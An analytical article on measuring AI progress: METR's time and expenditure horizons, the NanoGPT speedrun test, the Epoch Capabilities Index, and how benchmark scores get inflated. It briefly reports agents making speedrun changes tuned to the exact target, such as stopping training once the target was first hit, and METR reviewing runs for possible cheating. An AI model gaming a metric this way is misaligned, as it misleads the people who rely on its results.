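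A time horizon makes little sense for some activities. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model's 50% horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about a long film can have a simple answer, and people can skip through the film to find it. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

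### Which claims hold up

The strongest claim is that AI models' horizons on METR's kind of software task have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling about every five to eight months. This range allows for uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 and for a version of the trend that uses only fully private tasks and the very short SWAA tasks. That version gives a doubling time of about eight months, with wide error bars. METR notes that setting GPT-2's horizon, the trend's starting point, at either half a second or three seconds would not change the slope much.

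It is also safe to say that horizons on these tasks have grown faster since 2024, but the exact rate is much less certain, and a doubling time of 89 days should not be treated as a constant. Claims that a new model has a 12-hour horizon, has narrowly beaten a rival, or is above the trend depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

To METR's credit, it published enough data and code for outsiders to find this out. But for most tasks, the public data include only one combined human time, not the individual attempts. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. Of the biases examined in that reanalysis, this is the only one that could still change the doubling time.

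## What METR built when its first task suite ran out

By spring 2026, METR was short of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May and posted its warning about values above 16 hours the same day.

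### Why longer tasks are hard to make

The obvious remedy was to write longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post written before METR published the Mythos result, asked for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. It also asked whether METR had other priorities or could not hire people to design such tasks.

Part of the problem is money, because METR pays people to attempt its tasks. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. People failed almost half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so METR would need about four attempts to get two successful times. That would cost $24,000 for a 40-hour task, compared with about $600 for a one-hour task. Paying people to attempt 30 of the 40-hour tasks this way would cost $720,000.

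Testing the models is slow too, and typically takes at least one to two weeks even with the existing tasks. METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, and people review every run flagged as possible cheating.

Success also becomes harder to define. A program can check whether a script converts a file correctly, but Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. A task designer can remove these complications, but doing so makes the task less like a real week of work.

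The new tasks may not stay useful for long, either. If time horizons double every four months, the best model's will grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months. METR could easily spend that long building the tasks.

### Measuring optimization in dollars

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that does not need new long tasks. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The measure works for optimization problems, where the goal is to improve a single number, such as a program's running time.

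Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent. An agent makes it 1% faster with its first $1,000, but only 1.2% faster after spending $3,000. Since $3,000 of human work also makes the program 1.2% faster, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

This is puzzling because running the agent twice for $1,000 each time ought to give 2%. METR explains it by comparing the work to picking apples. Agents pick faster than people but can't reach as high, so once an agent has picked the apples on the low branches, it has little left to pick on a second run.

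METR's new measure, the expenditure horizon, fixes two weaknesses of the time horizon. The time horizon scores each run as a pass or a fail, which discards information about how close the agent came. The expenditure horizon uses the whole curve of progress against spending, so METR can tell models apart with fewer runs. It also counts what the agent spends on experiments, which the time horizon leaves out.

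### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) had argued in an April note on the speedrun that such contests let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

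To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These had taken 142 hours and produced speed-ups totaling 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each record from the code and related discussions. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR raised all of the model's estimates by 58%, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

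METR then gave six models one run each, starting from a record set in March 2026 with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips. Training times vary by chance, so METR did more than 40 reruns of each claimed improvement.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Contestants get a similar speed-up from one or two typical records.

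The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were tricks tuned to the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model first hit it. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the results underwhelming but added that the newest models could change that assessment. METR reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that Opus 4.8's speed-up was worth about $3,750 of human work, much less than the $10,000 available for the run. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would have been much cheaper but doubts it would have changed the horizons much, because the agents' progress had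 largely leveled off.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found costs to be much less of a problem on METR's older tasks. In its reanalysis, time horizons still doubled about every three months when it capped AI spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost. The findings are compatible because agents are cheap when they can do a task at all, but extra spending helps little on the speedrun, where they have to improve a program that 38 people have been refining for two years.

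### How far to trust the dollar figures

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated it for the two best models under three assumptions.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the assumed human cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR says the models' ranking stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the top row. The $14,400 figure is well above the limit for a run, so it seems to depend on extending the curve beyond METR's measurements.

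The main estimate of $2,500 is probably too low. METR did not count one contestant's background thinking and discussions, which he put at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, while METR counted an average of 24 hours per record. Including this time would roughly double the human cost and make the agents look better.

METR ran each model only once, so its error bars cover the noise in timing a finished program but not the possibility that the same agent would find different improvements on a second run.

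Contamination makes it difficult to repeat the test on later models. METR first tried starting from a record set in November 2024, but the models already knew some of the later improvements, and METR did not use those runs as evidence. As far as METR could tell, the March 2026 starting point avoids this problem, since no model showed knowledge of later records. But AI had produced at least one of the records before March 2026, so agents probably had fewer easy gains left. Future models may learn the answers in training if METR keeps the same starting point, but moving it forward would give them a harder problem than earlier models faced. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on the speedrun.

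These results can't go on the time-horizon chart either. The $3,300 is a budget for one problem, not a task length, and the agent spent most of it on computing. It could be mistaken for a time horizon because it equals 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

The expenditure horizon also has an upper limit. Agents' progress now slows faster than people's as spending rises. If that changes, the two curves may never cross, and there will be no horizon. METR would then report the effective price of each 1% of improvement made by agents.

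### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares an agent working alone with a person working alone, but many researchers now work with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of people working this way. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains a language model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

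This is one model's advantage over another model, not over working without AI. The design is still attractive for tracking progress, because METR can keep comparing new models with their predecessors without finding people who will work unaided for days. But errors would compound if METR multiplied the results of many comparisons together. If five comparisons in a row were each 20% too high, their product would be about 2.5 times the true value.

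### Joining new tasks to the old trend

In November METR returned to time horizons with its second suite of tasks. In the full title of their post, Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The human times for the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Estimates are much cheaper than timed attempts at tasks this long, but less accurate.

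A secondary report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, across both suites. METR's January figures were 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so the new tasks don't seem to have changed the estimated pace much.

To calculate one doubling time from two suites, METR has to make their results comparable. Both suites use human hours, so a 20-hour horizon should in principle mean the same on either. But GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed only part of its suite in January.

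A common solution is to run some models on both suites and rescale one set of results until those models match. The January results show how much this depends on the choice of models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks and 3.5 on the revised ones. Using that ratio to convert Opus 4.5's horizon to the original scale would give 494 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 on the revised ones, and using its ratio would give 206. METR measured 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The two converted values differ by a factor of 2.4, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

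Using many models would reduce this error, but few models are suitable for linking ordinary tasks to very long ones. If success falls with task length at the rate METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 3.5-minute horizon would complete a 40-hour task about once in 700 attempts, so running it on the new suite would reveal almost nothing. The newest models are also unsuitable, because they solve nearly everything in the old suite. METR would have to rely on models in between, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon has a very wide margin of error.

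Errors in the human times also distort the trend more when METR combines two suites. The consistent error that ErnestScribbler tested, which changes horizons by a factor of 2.3, has little effect on the trend when it applies to every task. If it applies only to the new tasks, it mainly shifts the horizons of the latest models, and the trend gains or loses 1.2 doublings, or almost five months of progress at the same rate of one doubling every four months.

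Better scaffolds can distort the comparison too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticized METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, even though much of the practical progress in 2025 came from such software. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it may choose for an evaluation. If it uses them, some of the measured progress will come from software that older models never had.

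Kinniment and colleagues also present a combined index, the MCI, with its own statistical model. An index can put results from different kinds of tests on one scale, including tests that nobody has timed humans on. However, its points have no obvious meaning. Forecasters could use an index to see whether progress is speeding up, but they would need another step to predict when AI could complete a month-long project.

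### Tasks that need judgment

Longer tasks don't answer the objection that METR measures mainly tidy work, though *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* credits METR with trying to improve this. Training also favors tidy work, because developers can automatically reward a model when its code runs or its answer to a math problem is right. They can't easily do this when a model chooses a new research direction, which may take months to prove good or bad. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considered the central question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work like choosing a research direction.

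METR therefore added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

That statement is less decisive than it sounds. It summarizes a news article about METR's post and reduces the scores to useful or not useful, so a design that narrowly missed being useful counts the same as a worthless one. METR criticized this weakness of pass-or-fail scoring in July. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of designs. If METR had scored ten independent designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 50 designs, the upper limit would be about 6%.

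Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. He also said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Kapoor co-writes AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that reported the experiment in which researchers rejected two AI-written papers, so the result fits a view he already held.

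These tasks cover work that METR could not measure before, but they don't yet show a trend. To find one, METR would need to score future models by the same standards, which will be difficult when its own researchers decide what is useful. A design that would have helped them in 2023 may be useless now because they already have something better.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that the division between coding and judgment is too simple. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself. But if the figures are roughly right, agents can still do badly at coding in a real company, even though coding is one of their strengths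 on benchmarks.

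## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests combined into one score

Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and a typical benchmark is useful for only one to three years. Epoch tries to avoid both problems by reusing existing scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from Epoch's public hub into one number per model, so people can compare models that have no tests in common.

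Three mathematics tests show why combining tests is useful. According to Epoch AI, the first version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 1% of the competition problems in Mock AIME. GPT-5, on its medium reasoning setting, solved 87% of Mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-4 solved so much of GSM8K that the test can't measure how far ahead GPT-5 is, and FrontierMath can't distinguish GPT-4 from weaker models because they would all score about zero.

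### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. METR also uses the logistic function σ for time horizons, but Epoch infers difficulty from the scores alone instead of timing people. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

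Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.15, with difficulties of 130 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 82% on the easier one and 18% on the harder one. If a later model improves from 155 to 160, its score on the easier benchmark rises only from 97.7% to 98.9%, while its score on the harder one rises from 68% to 82%.

Slopes vary considerably between real tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model's index score must rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML result to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same improvement on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, while WeirdML tracks progress over a much wider range.

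### How overlapping tests tie the scale together

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.15, the third model's capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one.

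Epoch does this for all models and benchmarks at once, while also estimating the slopes. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models produced more outliers.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the ECI scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between these two models, which were released about 14 months apart. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% better than one with 130.

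The paper used least squares to find the best-fitting values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes their average with a 90% interval. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its ability. The two models with fixed scores have no error bars, because the other models' intervals are measured relative to them.

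### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. One unit on that scale equals about 24 of today's ECI points.

They found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about 13 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend in a straight line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

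To make that number easier to interpret, they related the models' capabilities to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. The relationship implies that horizons double about every four months and that the 2028 forecast corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

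The forecast's 17 weeks seem to include all 168 hours in each week. Putting 4.4 units into the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, and 17 is closer to 11. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so a reader who applied that convention to the 17 weeks would underestimate the forecast about fourfold.

Ho and colleagues also estimate how quickly developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. Within a family, differences in capability should come mainly from training compute. They used these differences to estimate how much compute contributes, then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given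 capability falls sixfold each year.

That figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give five-fold and four-fold reductions a year, but Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold reduction. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no reason to exclude it, and their overall range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. The index makes a long comparison possible, but twelve models from one company are a weak basis for separating the effect of compute from that of better methods.

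### An alarm for sudden acceleration

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, capability scores might climb faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would detect this. They simulated models and benchmarks, doubled the pace of progress at a chosen date, and gave each simulated model only a quarter of the tests. Then they estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend, placing the bend where it best fit the data. With moderate noise, this detected the doubling within two to three months.

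They also ran simulations with no acceleration, and the method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, a detection should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method catches every real doubling.

Ho and colleagues are clear about this in the paper, and recommend the method only for flagging cases that need further investigation. But in its plain-language summary, Epoch AI promises reliable detection within two to three months and leaves out the false alarms. The omission matters because Epoch AI also presents the method there as a possible early warning for the world.

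Applied to real models, the method detected an acceleration in April 2024. Progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021 and got a similar answer. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a rate about 90% higher. Using data that include models released up to August 2026, Epoch also found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year.

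The rate before the bend depends heavily on the oldest models. In the scores that Epoch AI published with the 90% finding, GPT-3.5 has 118.6 points, GPT-4 has 125.8 a year later, and GPT-4 Turbo has 127.3 in April 2024. The best score rose by 7 points in the first year and by only 1.5 in the next 13 months. Starting the series with GPT-4 would lower the rate before the bend to little more than 1 point a year and make the acceleration more than tenfold. Epoch warns that its estimates for models released before 2023 are very uncertain, and the acceleration looks moderate only if those models are included.

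Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation either. The bend came five months before the first reasoning model. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning. In Epoch's later data, their best score rose from 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year.

Epoch AI examined the acceleration more thoroughly in April 2026, using the ECI, METR's time horizons and two indexes it built from mathematics tests and from WeirdML. For each measure it tested eight possible trends, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each trend to only the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the exercise. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any data.

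Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch still found acceleration after filling in the days between releases, which it did because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

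Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three positive results are also less independent than they look. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and FrontierMath, which the ECI also includes, so the two agree partly because they share data.

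### Google DeepMind's money and Anthropic's version

Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses the funding and describes the ECI as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. The *Overview* also gives the number of benchmarks in the index as 41.

This arrangement is much better than the one for FrontierMath. Paying for the paper did not give the funder private access to test answers, and Epoch has published the code and most of the scores, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The remaining risk is the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than the formula predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognizing where a photograph was taken, while several Claude models did worse. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction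 and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. Including more image tests would therefore help Google's ranking, and including more programming tests would help Anthropic's. Epoch has to choose which tests to include, though there is no sign that Google influenced the selection.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. Globaia reports that METR has used this version to study the pace of research inside the company, and that METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR's included newer, unreleased models. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks.) An internal index can cover models and tests that outsiders never see, which makes it more current than Epoch's, but outsiders can't recalculate it. Its points may not match Epoch's, so comparing how fast the two indexes are rising is safer than comparing their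 scores.

### How the scores change when the data change

Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Three editions of Epoch's data show the size of the revisions.

| Model | Autumn 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | 113.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
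| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.4 | 140.6 |
| o1 | 140.7 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 147.4 | 146.9 |

Most of these changes are small, but Kimi K2 gained almost 6 points, equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Revisions also affect short trends. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at about 150, so raising o1's score shrank the gap between them. Progress from o1 to GPT-5 works out at 14.7 points a year in the first edition but 11.5 in the latest, though neither model has changed. Close rankings can also flip, as when Gemini 3 Flash went from ahead of GPT-5.2 in the second edition to behind it in the third.

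The long trend is steadier. Ho and colleagues recalculated the yearly improvement 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Including models from before 2023 lowered the rate more, to 0.42.

They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for popular tests. They compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but whether a developer reported a score doesn't reliably show whether it trained for the test.

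Some biases remain in the data. Where a model has several scores on a benchmark from different test setups, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favors models that people have tested often. Epoch AI also fills gaps in older benchmarks with developers' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they include bad results as well as good ones. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far open models are behind closed ones.

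### More than one kind of ability

A single number works only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and on the whole they do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation on average, using one capability number per model.

But models also have specialties. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences in scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because Claude models tend to combine strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

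Epoch now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, meaning its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The separate indexes are useful for forecasting one kind of work. The general index is still an average over the tests people have chosen to write, and a highly specialized model can get a low score even if it excels in its own field.

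### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The acceleration finding depends on this, because "twice as fast" compares improvements at different places on the scale. If a point represents less improvement at higher scores, the best models can gain more points each year without improving any faster.

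The objection is that nobody can observe the size of an improvement. Testers observe scores, and the logistic curve converts them into distances. With a slope of 0.15, going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark takes 2.7 points on the index, while going from 88% to 98% takes 12.7. With a straight line, both gains would take the same number of points. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. The data therefore can't be used to tell which curve gives the right distances.

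The acceleration disappears if every ECI point above 127, roughly the best score in April 2024, counts as 8/15 of a point. Growth after the bend is then 8 points a year instead of 15, the same as before the bend, and every model keeps its rank. A benchmark that only separates models above 127 would fit the new scale just as well, with a steeper slope. Only benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 127 could show that the new scale is worse, and many cover too narrow a range to help much.

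The choice of tests adds to the problem. More than half of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper date from 2024 or later, and many of them test programming, mathematics or tool use. The older ones more often test common sense, general knowledge and reading. Reasoning models may therefore have gained points partly because people began writing tests that suited them. Randomly dropping benchmarks would not reveal this bias, because the remaining ones would share it.

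METR's trend also joins very short tasks to longer ones, and GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes was close to the point where they meet. The acceleration in time horizons is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

People's impressions don't support treating the scale's steps as equal either. In the paper, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1 unit, yet many users found the earlier one more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor. Both explanations are possible, but if impressions are this unreliable, they can't show that the scale is linear.

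The best reply is that ECI points have a definite meaning even if they don't measure intelligence in equal steps. On any one benchmark, each point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. With a slope of 0.15, a gain of 8 points a year multiplies the odds by 3.3, and a gain of 15 multiplies them by 9.5. Whether the odds on a fixed test began to grow that much faster is a factual question that doesn't depend on how anyone defines capability. Answering it requires a test wide enough to measure models from before and after 2024. WeirdML comes closest among Epoch's measures, and its lack of acceleration somewhat supports the objection.

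Part of the change would also appear however the scale was stretched, because it depends only on ranks and dates. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, has a higher score than any non-reasoning model in Epoch's series until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. The two models' error bars overlap, and a different mix of tests could reverse their order. The comparison is still reasonable evidence that reasoning brought a jump in ability, though it doesn't show that the faster growth afterwards was real.

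It matters less for forecasting benchmark scores whether each point represents the same gain in capability, because a scale is useful for forecasting if trends on it predict later results. It is fair to say that the best models' results on Epoch's mix of tests improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024. Saying the same of AI capability in general requires assuming that each point does represent the same gain, which can't be tested with benchmark scores.

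## How AI developers use these tests in training and in launch claims

Scores can also rise faster than ability because developers know which tests people watch. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure once people have a reason to raise it. Forecasters' tests are especially vulnerable because developers also use them to advertise new models.

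A developer can inflate a score by training on the test's own problems, training on many tasks of the same kind, tuning the scaffold to the test, or quoting only its best results.

### Training on the test problems

A model that has trained on a test's problems should do much worse on new or private problems of the same difficulty. Epoch found no clear sign of such a gap on the FrontierMath problems whose answers it had kept from OpenAI. When METR excluded public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, though training on those tasks is only one possible explanation.

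When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome, dated June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on these and Sol scored 5.5%. Sol's score rose to 11.5% when it hit the test's step limit less often.

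The new version may also be harder, which could explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%. OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may not allow a full attack, so a perfect score could be impossible. Comparing the two models is more informative. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol on the new flaws, even using Sol's higher figure, so memory can't explain all of Astra's improvement. A forecaster who had only the original test would have thought there was no room left for improvement.

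### Training on many similar tasks

Developers can prepare a model for a test without having the test's actual problems. They can use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic grader scores each attempt. For a programming task, the grader might run the code through a set of software tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked.

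Specialized companies build environments, the simulated software in which a model works, and sell them to AI developers with tasks and graders. One environment might be a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. Another might be a software project with a bug to fix, like the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for an Epoch newsletter, report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. METR's share of its first large grant was about $17 million, less than 2% of that amount.

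Good training tasks have a lot in common with good test tasks. If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, training has no better attempts to favor over worse ones. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Benchmark builders likewise want tasks that a program can grade and that current models sometimes get right.

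Some companies build environments for both training and testing. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one that has backing from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Training is the bigger market by far. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that the company got perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks.

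Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. If they have trained on tasks like those in a test, the score will overstate how well their models do real work, unless the test is more realistic than the training. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors admitted that METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than developers do, on a far smaller budget.

AI developers could train even on the tasks behind METR's newer measures. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of training environments, has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks and on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used for its expenditure horizon. Training material for the speedrun would be easy to get, though the bounties don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it.

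Held-out problems can't reveal this kind of training, because a model that has practiced thousands of similar tasks will also do well on private and new ones. Uneven progress would suggest it, with fast gains on work that a program can grade and slow gains on other work. METR's and Epoch's results show some of this unevenness, but the reason may be that work that needs judgment is harder for AI.

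Forecasts also depend on how long developers can keep scaling up this training. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. If its share of a developer's computing starts at 1% and grows fivefold each year, it reaches 25% after two years and cannot grow fivefold again. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* thought the four-month doubling time already included the easy gains in coding, and expected that pace to continue without speeding up again. Both forecasts are educated guesses, and METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown so far.

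### Could a developer game METR's chart?

In late 2025 a critic argued on an internet forum that a developer could easily get a longer horizon by paying a vendor for tasks similar to METR's and training on them. Over that year, the best models' horizons had risen from about one hour to about four, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so anyone could read what they were about. Most of those in the one-to-four-hour range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems.

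The critic didn't accuse any developer of doing this on purpose. Companies wanted models that were good at these things anyway, and OpenAI had openly said it was targeting some of them. The critic objected that METR's chart measured exactly what developers were working on, so people shouldn't draw conclusions from it about other abilities.

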